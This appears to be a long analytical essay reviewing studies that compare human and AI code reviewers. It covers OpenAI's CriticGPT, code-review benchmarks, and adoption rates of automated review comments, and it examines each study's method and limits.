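Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, used ten models that are now out of date to simulate the back-and-forth that reviewers and code authors often have before they agree on a change. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduce problems from three benchmarks to a single sentence each. The same model then played a user who commented on each attempt, and the programming model had up to five rounds to solve the problem.

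One problem asks how long an airline passenger will wait for lunch, given the speed of two flight attendants and the order in which they serve the seats. The summary leaves out most of these details. The simulated user could supply them in one of four ways:

- **Sentence:** a single comment, for example that the program serves the seats in the wrong order.
- **Paragraph:** a longer critique, which might add that the two attendants work at the same time.
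- **Code feedback:** the faulty lines, with suggested replacements.
- **Query rephrasing:** a new version of the short request with more useful details, but no direct comment on the program.

Pan and colleagues also had the models criticise their own programs for five rounds without a user. The table shows the average share of tests passed:

| Setting | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
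| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short problem, self-criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Short problem, sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Short problem, paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Short problem, code feedback | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Short problem, query rephrasing | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

This result supports a second model less strongly than it first appears to, because the simulated user had the full problem and a correct solution, while a model criticising itself had only the short version. Self-criticism cannot reveal details missing from that version, such as the order in which an airline serves its seats. Most of the difference therefore reflects what the user knew, and a reviewer of new code has no correct solution to consult.

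The exchange ended as soon as a program passed all the tests, which also kept later comments from breaking it. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers worked without this rule, and GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs.

Rephrasing the question did badly on LiveCodeBench, scoring lower than self-criticism. Pan and colleagues suggest that rephrasing sometimes helps a model recognise a well-known problem from its training data, which wouldn't work with LiveCodeBench's newer problems. Explicit comments on the program were more reliable than rephrasing.

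The programs often improved even after the user had misjudged whether they were correct. For the stronger models, code feedback made programs worse more often when its overall verdict was right than when it was wrong. A reviewer can be right that a program has a fault and still suggest the wrong lines to fix it. The models' rankings also changed, by as many as four places on LiveCodeBench, so the best model on a single attempt wasn't always the best at using feedback.

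In a debate, models see one another's answers and can revise their own. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested this with 23 small models on arithmetic, mathematics and general knowledge. Debate was 3 to 7 points more accurate than a single answer, except in arithmetic, where the models were already nearly perfect. Teams of different models overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised the mixed teams' accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Their accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round.

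Much of that benefit seems to come from extra computation. Taking one model's most common answer from nine independent attempts at each question worked at least as well as a debate with the same budget. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that identical models do better when each corrects its own answers than when they debate without guidance.

Voting is harder to organise for code, because two correct programs may have no lines in common. One solution is to run several programs on the same input and take the most common output, much as Ron and colleagues did with their groups of three. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Song compared a reviewer with this kind of voting at the same cost.

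## How human and automated critics compare on the same code

Studies in which people and automated critics review the same code disagree about whether people or automated critics do better, largely because the studies define a real fault differently. Cihan and colleagues' test of models as approvers and the experiments with second reviewers don't allow this comparison, because they didn't have people review the same programs.

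Suppose a pull request contains five faults. A colleague reports two of them, and a model reports three, including one of the colleague's two. If researchers use the colleague's comments as the answer key, the model has a recall of 50% and a precision of 33%, while the colleague scores 100% on both by definition. Measured against all five faults, the model has a recall of 60% and the colleague 40%, and both have a precision of 100%.

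Nobody has a complete list of the faults in real software. Researchers can plant faults in known places, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. They can also use programs that fail tests, though this mostly limits them to short problems with thorough tests.

### Explaining why a program fails

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, used failing programs. They were studying self-repair, in which a model explains why its program failed a test and then writes a new version. To find out whether poor explanations were holding GPT-4 back, they had 16 people explain the faults in 40 of its programs. Each program received explanations from two people and two explanations from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each. The table shows how many repairs passed the tests:

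| Difficulty | With GPT-4's explanations | With people's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64% | 62.21% |
| Interview | 19.33% | 45.67% |
| Competition | 3.67% | 14.67% |
| All programs | 33.30% | 52.60% |

The relative gap widens with difficulty, and Olausson and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 falls further behind people on complex tasks. But judging by the averages, 28 of the programs were introductory and only six came from each harder level, so the trend is weak evidence for that claim.

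The main difference was accuracy. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly wrong, compared with seven of the 80 written by people. That could account for nearly the whole gap in successful repairs. If wrong explanations never led to a working repair, the remaining explanations succeeded about 56% of the time when GPT-4 wrote them and 58% when a person did. People also said they were unsure in seven explanations, which GPT-4 never did.

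Everyone knew the programs were faulty, so the experiment tested diagnosis rather than the ability to notice a fault in code that looks fine. It also used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and did not record how long people took.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI paid contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and used the ratings in training, but the contractors overlooked bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers trained to help the contractors by commenting on faults in code.

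Most of the training data came from a procedure they called tampering:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written to insert subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor ranked three model-written critiques along with their own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique mentioned the bug, missed anything serious, or included trivial or invented problems.
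4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors could check whether a critique caught the inserted bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code had no known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT also used a search. It generated 28 candidate critiques, and software chose the one with the highest value of

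reward-model score + length modifier × number of passages commented on.

A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints. OpenAI could adjust this balance by changing the modifier, without retraining the model. The standard version commented on about four passages.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that text, so a path in a folder called "/safedir_private" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out that similarly named folders could defeat the check, but it also exaggerated the seriousness of other issues in the same program.

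### CriticGPT, contractors and teams

The human critics were contractors who worked on ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On code with inserted bugs, the raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with some of the code libraries. They expect that some people could have done better than the models.

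CriticGPT's lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time. These natural bugs were generally less severe and easier for people to spot, so the smaller lead can't be attributed only to the bugs being natural. The selection also favoured people, because the set included only bugs that a contractor had already caught. The inserted bugs were like those in CriticGPT's training data. CriticGPT had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is one way that training on inserted bugs can make a critic worse at finding natural ones.

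In a third arrangement, contractors teamed with CriticGPT, starting with its comments and deleting, editing or adding to them as they saw fit. On ChatGPT's own bugs, these teams covered serious problems much more fully than contractors alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT. Contractors alone made the fewest trivial or invented complaints, CriticGPT the most, and the teams fell in between. For a given level of coverage, the teams made fewer such complaints than CriticGPT did at any setting of its length modifier.

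Contractors working in teams with CriticGPT mainly helped by removing its bad comments. They added their own comments less often, so a team would probably miss many of the bugs that CriticGPT missed. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of contractors working alone 60.4% of the time, and preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone about as often.

A controlled study of expert developers found less benefit from this kind of help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the model's review redirected the developers' attention. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The contractors in OpenAI's experiment reviewed short answers, where there is less code to neglect.

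CriticGPT's ability to find bugs did not always help people make the right decision. In another OpenAI experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw in the incorrect one.

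The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and checked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down "flawless" answers this severely only 6% of the time. Wrong critiques may have persuaded some raters, but the result suggests that a critic can find faults that human raters missed.

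### Using human comments as the answer key

Many studies of automated reviewers nonetheless rely on such a key. For *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 comments in which people suggested improvements to 179 pull requests in open-source projects. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, review the same files.

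GPT-4 Turbo made the same suggestion as the human reviewer in 45 cases, or 10%. The figure is 23% if it includes cases where the model identified the same kind of issue in the same place but was vague or proposed a different solution. In one pull request, the author had changed a constant from a "Time" to a "Duration", and the reviewer asked the author to rename it too, but GPT-4 Turbo made no suggestions for that change. The researchers also pointed the model towards the kind of problem a person had found, for example by asking whether the functions had appropriate names, but it still approved the code every time.

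This looks like a clear win for people until one considers the rest of the model's comments. GPT-4 Turbo made 1,290 in total, and 1,189 of them matched nothing a person had written. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of these:

| Assessment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 |
| Not meaningful | 68 |
| Too generic to act on | 86 |
| Researchers couldn't judge | 23 |

If the sample is typical, about 470 of the unmatched comments were meaningful, slightly more than the 447 suggestions that people made. Adding the 101 comments that matched a person's gives roughly 570 meaningful comments from GPT-4 Turbo, and the human reviewers had raised about 18% of those issues. GPT-4 Turbo at least partly matched a similar share of the human suggestions, 23%, so each kind of reviewer missed most of what the other found.

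The two sets of comments may not be equally valuable, since a "meaningful" comment only had to be worth a developer's consideration. Still, some were important. One program shortened two lists of website addresses if they were too long, but stored the shortened second list under the first list's name. GPT-4 Turbo noticed this bug, which the human reviewers had missed.

Giving GPT-4 Turbo more information made it worse at code review. When Crupi and colleagues added the pull request's description, the other changed files and the files they depended on, its exact matches fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of pull requests it approved without comment rose from 4% to 56%. Models have become much better at handling long inputs since then, so this result in particular may be out of date.

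### Turning comments into tests

Matching comments by meaning takes a lot of human judgement. Software can compare their wording instead, but two reviewers may describe the same fault in completely different words. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, get around this by testing whether a review leads to the right change. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, works as follows:

1. A model turns a human reviewer's comment into a test that fails on the submitted code and passes on the version written after the review.
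2. An automated reviewer comments on the submitted code.
3. A coding agent revises the code using those comments, without seeing the test.
4. The reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes.

The final benchmark has 234 tests from 184 pull requests. In March 2026, the results were:

| Reviewer | Comments | Tests passed | Tests passed per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 5.6 |
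| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% | 4.3 |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 10.3 |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 14.5 |
| Human reviewers | 234 | 100% | 100 |

The four tools together passed 41.5% of the tests. Human comments scored 100%, but this follows from the study's design. Zhang and colleagues kept a comment only if the coding agent could use it to pass the corresponding test, so that later failures would reflect the automated review and not the agent's limitations. Of the 481 human comments that had a test, 234 (49%) met this condition. Some of the others may have had bad tests, but before this selection, human comments clearly did not always lead to a successful revision.

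The tests can also penalise a reviewer for proposing a different solution. In one project, a new database field allowed text of up to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a TextField, which has no such limit. Claude Code spotted the problem but suggested raising the limit to 400. The test checked whether the code contained the word "TextField", so Claude Code got no credit. That seems fair here, since a higher limit only postpones the problem, but such a test would also reject a good solution that used another name.

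About 82% of the tests inspect the code's text or structure. The other 42 run the program, and on those Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%. Claude Code's lead over the other two therefore comes entirely from tests that don't check what the program does.

Zhang and colleagues also read 92 of the tools' comments, from only six pull requests, and judged 84% of them useful. This is about twice the share that Crupi and colleagues considered meaningful, perhaps because the tools are newer.

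The tools commented more than people did on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design, documentation and ease of maintenance. Comments on those last three subjects often depend on a project's own conventions. In one case, a reviewer asked the author to detect a computing environment the same way the project's existing code did. An outsider could not have learned that convention from the change alone. Scoring the tools against maintainers' comments therefore rewards familiarity with the project as well as reviewing skill. A team may want both, but it could provide some of that familiarity by writing down its conventions.

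### Asking people to rank the reviews

Human judges can compare code reviews without an answer key. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) took 280 requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, a site where programmers ask strangers to review their code. Four judges ranked the three most popular human reviews of each request alongside one by GPT-3.5.

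The judges ranked GPT-3.5's review first more often than any other. They ranked it significantly higher than even the review the asker had accepted. Their rankings of the human reviews generally agreed with the site's votes, so they were not choosing at random.

But GPT-3.5 also wrote more polished prose. Heumüller and Ortmeier told the judges to ignore style, but acknowledge that it may still have influenced them. The judges ranked the reviews by quality, without a list of known faults to check them against. To keep the work manageable, the researchers also excluded any example with a review longer than 1,000 characters, which may have removed the most thorough human reviews. The requests needed little outside context, so the human reviewers lacked the advantage that maintainers have in c-CRAB.

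GPT-3.5 beat people in the jury's evaluation, although it is much weaker than the tools that lost to people on c-CRAB. The jury favored reviews that read well, while reviews on c-CRAB were scored on whether they led to the changes a maintainer had requested.

### Agreement with human verdicts

Other researchers measure how often a model reaches the same verdict as a person. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build complete projects and used a model to check whether the results broke explicit rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. The model's verdicts agreed with the majority of human experts 85.2% of the time.

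Two reviewers can agree often by chance if both nearly always give the same answer. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.710, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. The model therefore did much better than guessing. But checking code against a written rule is easier than finding a fault that nobody has described, so this result supports using models to enforce rules more than it supports using them as general reviewers.

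In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (2026), Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues showed two models the original and refactored versions of 146 pieces of Java code and asked which was better. GPT-5 mini agreed with the human reviewers 91.8% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 82.9%. But they always counted the refactored version as correct, so a program that chose it every time would have scored 100%. The reviewers had also only confirmed that each refactoring was correct, which is not quite the same as preferring it.

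Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, but their counts give about 0.09. The models agreed in 115 of 146 cases, or 79%. Since both chose the refactored version most of the time, they would have agreed in about 77% of cases by chance.

The refactored version was also always shown second, which could have affected the results. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* that models often change their preference when the order changes. In the main part of that study, models scored the quality of model-written answers to programming tasks. For programs translated from one language to another, the best method's scores correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a simple measure of how much text the answer shares with a reference solution. For newly written programs, the gap was much smaller, with correlations of 0.69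 and 0.65.

### Which studies used model-written code

Only half of these comparisons used code that models had written:

| Study | Code reviewed | Written by models? | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | Short programming problems | Yes | Tests of the repaired programs |
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT's answers | Yes, with some bugs added by people | Known bugs and contractors' ratings |
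| Lu and colleagues | Complete projects | Yes | Experts' majority verdict |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers to programming tasks | Yes | People's scores |
| Crupi and colleagues | Open-source pull requests | Not chosen for this | Human comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | Open-source pull requests | Not chosen for this | Tests based on human comments |
| Heumüller and Ortmeier | Code posted for review | No, people submitted it | Four judges' rankings |
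| Amorim and colleagues | Open-source refactorings | Not chosen for this | Human approval of the refactoring |

Only the first two studies compared people and models as critics of model-written code, and in both the critic model was closely related to the model that wrote the code. GPT-4 explained its own mistakes, and CriticGPT started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT. Any weaknesses the critic shared with the writer would have lowered its performance, so a different model might have done better.

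In the two studies of pull requests, the human reviewers could draw on their knowledge of the project and, often, of the author. A maintainer reviewing an agent's pull request would still know the project but could rely much less on knowing the author. None of the eight studies had maintainers and a current model independently review the same agent-written pull requests.

### Planted bugs and real ones

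*RTLReviewBench* (late 2026) tested 12 newer models on reviewing code that describes digital circuits. Most of its bugs are real mistakes by models, confirmed by simulating the circuit, but it also includes a matching set of artificial bugs, planted for comparison. The reviewers missed real bugs more often than their results on the artificial ones would suggest, so a critic tested only on planted bugs may look better than it is.

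The models rejected working circuits more often than they missed bugs. The benchmark pairs each faulty circuit with a correct version, so a reviewer that rejects everything catches every bug but gets no pair completely right. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. On the hardest set, the best model judged both versions correctly in 77% of pairs. There were no human reviewers for comparison, and results for circuits may not carry over to ordinary software.

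Contractors designed OpenAI's inserted bugs to be subtle and checked them against an existing critic. These bugs were harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's natural bugs. Planted bugs can therefore make reviewing look easier or harder than it is, depending on how researchers make them.

Critics can also be scored against faults discovered after release. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses publicly recorded security vulnerabilities. These are real faults that reached released software, so a critic can get credit for finding something the developers missed. But a critic gets no credit for reporting a real weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

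Someone must also decide whether a critic's report describes the fault listed in the answer key. For the vulnerabilities, a model made the same decision as two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports. In both errors, the model rejected a report that the researchers accepted, so its grading may slightly understate what the critics found.

General code reviews are harder to judge. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) had three experienced engineers assess 60 automated reviews and tested whether a model could replace any of the engineers. The test compares how well the model and each engineer agree with the other two engineers, and gives the model a margin because its work is cheaper. With a margin of up to 0.2, the model could not replace anyone. At 0.3 it could replace two of the three, and at 0.5 all three. The engineers called the work complex and slow, so part of the difficulty may be that people disagree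 about which comments identify a real fault.

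## What becomes of automated review comments in working projects

Maintainers of a working project decide what to do about each review comment, so researchers can use those decisions to judge an automated reviewer without an answer key. The usual measure is the adoption rate, the share of a reviewer's suggested changes that end up in the code base. Researchers can compute it for thousands of comments, but developers accept or ignore suggestions for many reasons besides correctness.

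### A lower rate but as many changes

Zhong and colleagues compared adoption rates for people and agents in review conversations they collected from 300 open-source projects. GitHub labels accounts only as human or bot, and many bots run fixed scripts, so the researchers checked each bot's documentation and found 16 that used AI. They counted a bot's reviews only from the date its maker announced that it could work as an agent. For GitHub Copilot, that date was 19 May 2025. A comment that a person pasted in from ChatGPT would still count as human.

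They kept only comments on specific lines of code, and the adoption rate covers only those that include replacement code, which the author can apply directly. The last two rows of this table follow from the rates:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations begun | 155,397 | 123,393 |
| Suggestions with replacement code | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adoption rate | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Suggestions adopted | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
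| Suggestions not adopted | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

Projects adopted about as many suggestions from agents as from people, even though the adoption rate for agents' suggestions was less than a third as high. Developers therefore had a lot to read, receiving six agent suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from people.

The rates also reflect different habits, since agents included replacement code in 57% of the conversations they began and people in 21%. A person probably writes out the code when the fix is small and certain, and otherwise describes the problem. The gap is much smaller as a share of all conversations, with 9.4% of those begun by agents and 11.8% of those begun by people leading to an adopted suggestion. These figures leave out changes that authors made in response to comments without code, and most of those changes would add to the figure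 for people.

Projects also adopted different kinds of suggestions from agents and people, although the totals were similar. They adopted 16.7% of the agents' 33,019 suggestions about defects (about 5,500) and 53.7% of people's 616 (about 330). For improvements to working code, they adopted more suggestions from people (about 11,900) than from agents (about 9,000). The defect figures need some caution because GPT-4.1 mini sorted the comments and may have been influenced by labels such as "Potential issue", which agents often put at the start of theirs.

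These results mostly concern code written by people, since agents rarely reviewed their own or one another's code. When people reviewed agents' code, the conversations were 11.8% longer than when they reviewed other people's code. But 17% of their opening comments on agents' code were attempts to understand it, compared with 31% for human-written code. Reviewers may see less point in asking an agent why it did something.

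### How the researchers recognised an adopted suggestion

A suggestion counts as adopted if the pull request merged and a later commit (a saved set of changes) in it changed the exact line the suggestion addressed, leaving the code closer to the suggestion than to the original. The researchers also checked that nobody had undone the change before the merge. They measured closeness by dividing the number of terms two pieces of code share by the number of terms in the longer one.

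Suppose a reviewer of the faulty warehouse function suggests replacing `return list(set(shared))` with `return shared`, and the author writes `return sorted(shared)`. Ignoring punctuation, the similarity of two lines is the number of terms they share divided by the number of terms in the longer line. The new line's similarity is 2/3 to the suggestion and 2/4 to the original line, so the suggestion counts as adopted even though the author chose a different fix. If the author had left the line alone and sorted the list wherever the program uses it, the suggestion would count as unadopted, although the comment had exposed the fault and led to its repair.

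### Why developers leave suggestions alone

Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents began ended after the first comment, without a reply, whereas about half of people's conversations about human-written code continued past that point. The code's author may have fixed the problem without replying, or may never have read the comment.

To find out why developers turned suggestions down, Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 agent suggestions that had received a reply but were not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In one, an agent warned that a missing prefix would stop a program from compiling, and the developer replied that the build worked. In another 24.0%, the developers fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment still led to a fix. If the same share of unanswered suggestions also led to a different fix, agents' comments would have led to a fix about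 37% of the time instead of 16.6%. But developers may be more likely to answer a comment when they have acted on it, so 37% is probably too high.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 replies to agents' comments that developers had left unresolved in Python projects. In 114 cases, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate. For example, an agent objected to code that would fail on a missing value, and the developer answered that the team wanted the error. An agent can hardly learn such intentions from the changed lines alone, so some of these rejections reflect missing information more than poor analysis. Developers said the agent was wrong in only 67 replies. Here too, developers left most comments unanswered, replying to only 7% of the unresolved ones.

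Zhong and colleagues also found that projects rejected the pull request in 15.6% of conversations that ended with an agent's comment, compared with 7.8% of those that ended with a person's. They advise teams to have a person give the final response before a merge, but the figures don't show that this would help. When an author abandons a pull request, nobody answers the agent's comments, so the abandonment is why the agent commented last.

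### Effects on the size and complexity of code

Adopted suggestions from agents left code slightly longer and more complex than adopted suggestions from people did. Zhong and colleagues measured 111 properties of the code before and after 2,125 adopted suggestions from agents and 1,257 from people. Six differed significantly between the two groups, all of them measures of size or complexity.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate routes through a piece of code, so each new condition adds one. It rose by an average of 0.085 per agent suggestion, or about one new condition for every 12 suggestions, and fell by 0.002 per human suggestion. Agents also added one statement for every five suggestions, and people added one for every nine.

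A team that adopts thousands of such suggestions might notice the difference, but it doesn't necessarily mean the code is worse. Agents' suggestions were more often about defects, and fixing a program that doesn't check for an empty list usually means adding a condition. It would be fairer to compare people's and agents' fixes for the same kind of defect.

### How the definition changes the rate

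Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, found an even wider gap between people and automated reviewers, but with older tools. They studied reviewers that run through GitHub's built-in automation and use models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Four tools had enough comments in English for a full analysis. Two newer models judged whether the merged code addressed at least one specific point in each comment. They judged that it did for 0.9% to 19.2% of the automated comments, depending on the tool, and for 60.0% of people's comments in the same projects over the same periods.

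Their discussion describes these percentages as shares of valid comments, meaning those with a specific suggestion, but their table counts every comment. For valid comments with a clear outcome, the rates are about 9% for the tools and 79% for people. Much of the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For 84% of the comments from the most widely used tool, nobody changed the file between the comment and the merge, compared with 8% of people's comments.

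The design of a tool mattered at least as much as the model behind it. Among valid comments by GPT-4 models, developers acted on 26% of those from a tool that comments on specific lines and has detailed instructions to avoid generalities, compared with 1% of those from a tool that posts general comments. For the most widely used tool, the rate was 16.4% with GPT-4 models and 5.5% with GPT-3.5. Better models probably help, though the projects that chose GPT-4 may have differed in other ways.

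Cynthia and colleagues report much higher rates because they counted a comment as successful when someone marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of those from the coding tool Cursor, and 54.8% of Codex's. But someone may click "resolve" just to clear away a comment they have read, and a project can require people to resolve every thread before a merge.

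At Atlassian, which makes software for programming teams, a comment succeeds if an engineer changes the lines it concerns in the next commit. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, used this definition to evaluate the company's own tool. Most of the researchers work at Atlassian, which also sells the tool. The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | A comment succeeds if | Automated reviewers | People |
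|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged line is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | The merged code deals with at least one specific point | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | An engineer changes the lines in the next commit | 38.70% | 44.45% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | Not measured |

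The first and last studies both include Copilot, so the gap between 16.6% and 72.9% is probably due more to differences in definitions than to differences in the tools. A rate is useful mainly for comparing reviewers within one study.

### A reviewer that predicts what engineers will act on

RovoDev came much closer to people than the other tools did, at least in the week of July 2025 from which its percentages come. One likely reason is how it chooses its comments:

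1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the code change, its description, any linked request and Atlassian's review guidelines, and drafts comments.
2. GPT-4o mini discards comments that don't fit the change.
3. A smaller model discards comments that are unlikely to lead to a code change. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labelled according to whether engineers had acted on it.

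The third step spares engineers many vague remarks, such as "Needs improvement". It also means Atlassian judges the tool by nearly the measure it trained the filter to predict. Suppose engineers act on 60% of comments about unclear names but only 20% of those about a flawed design, because fixing the design takes days. A filter trained on those decisions would tend to keep comments about names and drop those about design. The adoption rate would rise, and the team might hear less about its most serious problems.

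In a separate test on past changes, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that only 7% of pull requests received at least one RovoDev comment that resembled a person's comment on nearby lines. Engineers still acted on more than a third of the tool's comments in daily use, so they evidently find some use in remarks that no colleague had thought to make.

Engineers' written feedback was mixed. One said the tool had caught a typing mistake that could have broken a feature, while another complained that it had mistaken JavaScript for PHP.

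### Whether decisions come sooner

Pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours from opening to completion, 30.8% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. They also had fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 compared with 4.45. But RovoDev comments only when it finds something that passes its filters, so the two groups may differ in size, language or difficulty. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared Atlassian's weekly figures from the year before the tool's wide release with those from the 24 weeks after it. Completion times and human comments both fell significantly. This is better evidence, though other changes at the company in the same months could also have contributed.

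Human reviewers may be commenting less because they look less closely once they see that a tool has commented, in which case the team would learn less from its reviews. RovoDev rarely repeats what people would have written, so some of the missing comments were probably about things the tool didn't mention. The researchers treat the fall in human comments as a saving in reviewers' effort, which it may be if authors fix simple problems before a colleague looks.

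*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an earlier industrial study, found that the average time to close a pull request rose 42% after automated review began, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though the trend varied between projects. Developers had to deal with faulty reviews and irrelevant comments, but most noticed a minor improvement in the code. The study used older models, so its results may not apply well to present tools.

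Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, looked for such effects across 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, dating from May 2022 to February 2026. They divided each project's history into the time before AI review, a period that began with its first review by a language model, and a period that began with its first review by an agent. The projects fell into three groups, and the table gives review time in days per thousand lines of changed code:

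| How the project took up AI review | Share of projects | Pull requests with AI review, model period | Pull requests with AI review, agent period | Review time before AI | Change by the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Heavily from the start | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Heavily once agents arrived | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

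Decisions came sooner in two of the three groups of projects. The third group, which relied on AI review most, had been the fastest to begin with and did not speed up. Dividing the time taken by the size of the change can make reviews of larger changes look faster, because a 100-line change that takes one day scores 10 days per 1,000 lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days scores 2. Agents tended to review larger changes in the two groups that became faster, so the measure may exaggerate the gain. Some of the gain is probably real, since reviews that an agent began in these groups were also less likely to take more than two days in total.

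In most of the faster reviews, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that he couldn't reproduce the bug but the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. The time saved may therefore come partly from people inspecting less.

The same study supports the claim that decisions often came sooner, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of reviews. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by six "smells", or warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. None of the six measures faults in the code, so the study can't show whether reviews involving AI caught more faults or fewer. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% for most arrangements that involved AI. Most of that difference came from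 a smell called "review buddies", in which the same reviewer looks at half or more of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI tool review nearly every change will show this smell for nearly every author, whether the reviews are good or bad.

### Figures from companies that make the tools

Anthropic also publishes figures from its own use of its review tool, in which several agents look for bugs and then check one another's findings to remove false ones. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that the tool found something to report in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

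Anthropic's figure would show very high precision only if engineers marked every false finding, and engineers at Atlassian rarely used the buttons for rating comments. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 reports, 200 of which are false, and engineers mark one false report in 25. They would mark eight, or 0.8% of all reports, although the tool's precision was only 80%. Anthropic's reviews may still be excellent, but to interpret the figure we would need to know how often engineers mark findings at all.

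InfoQ (2026) also reports Anthropic's figure that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. The figure doesn't measure how many of those comments prevented a fault. According to the tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a pull request, so a person still makes the decision.

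Companies' promotional figures can also differ from their research. Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* claims a reduction of 45%, "more than a full day", while the RovoDev paper reports 30.8%. In the paper, pull requests without RovoDev comments took a median of less than 21 hours, which is shorter than the claimed saving, so the promotional figure must use a different average or describe different pull requests.

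### What a high adoption rate can hide

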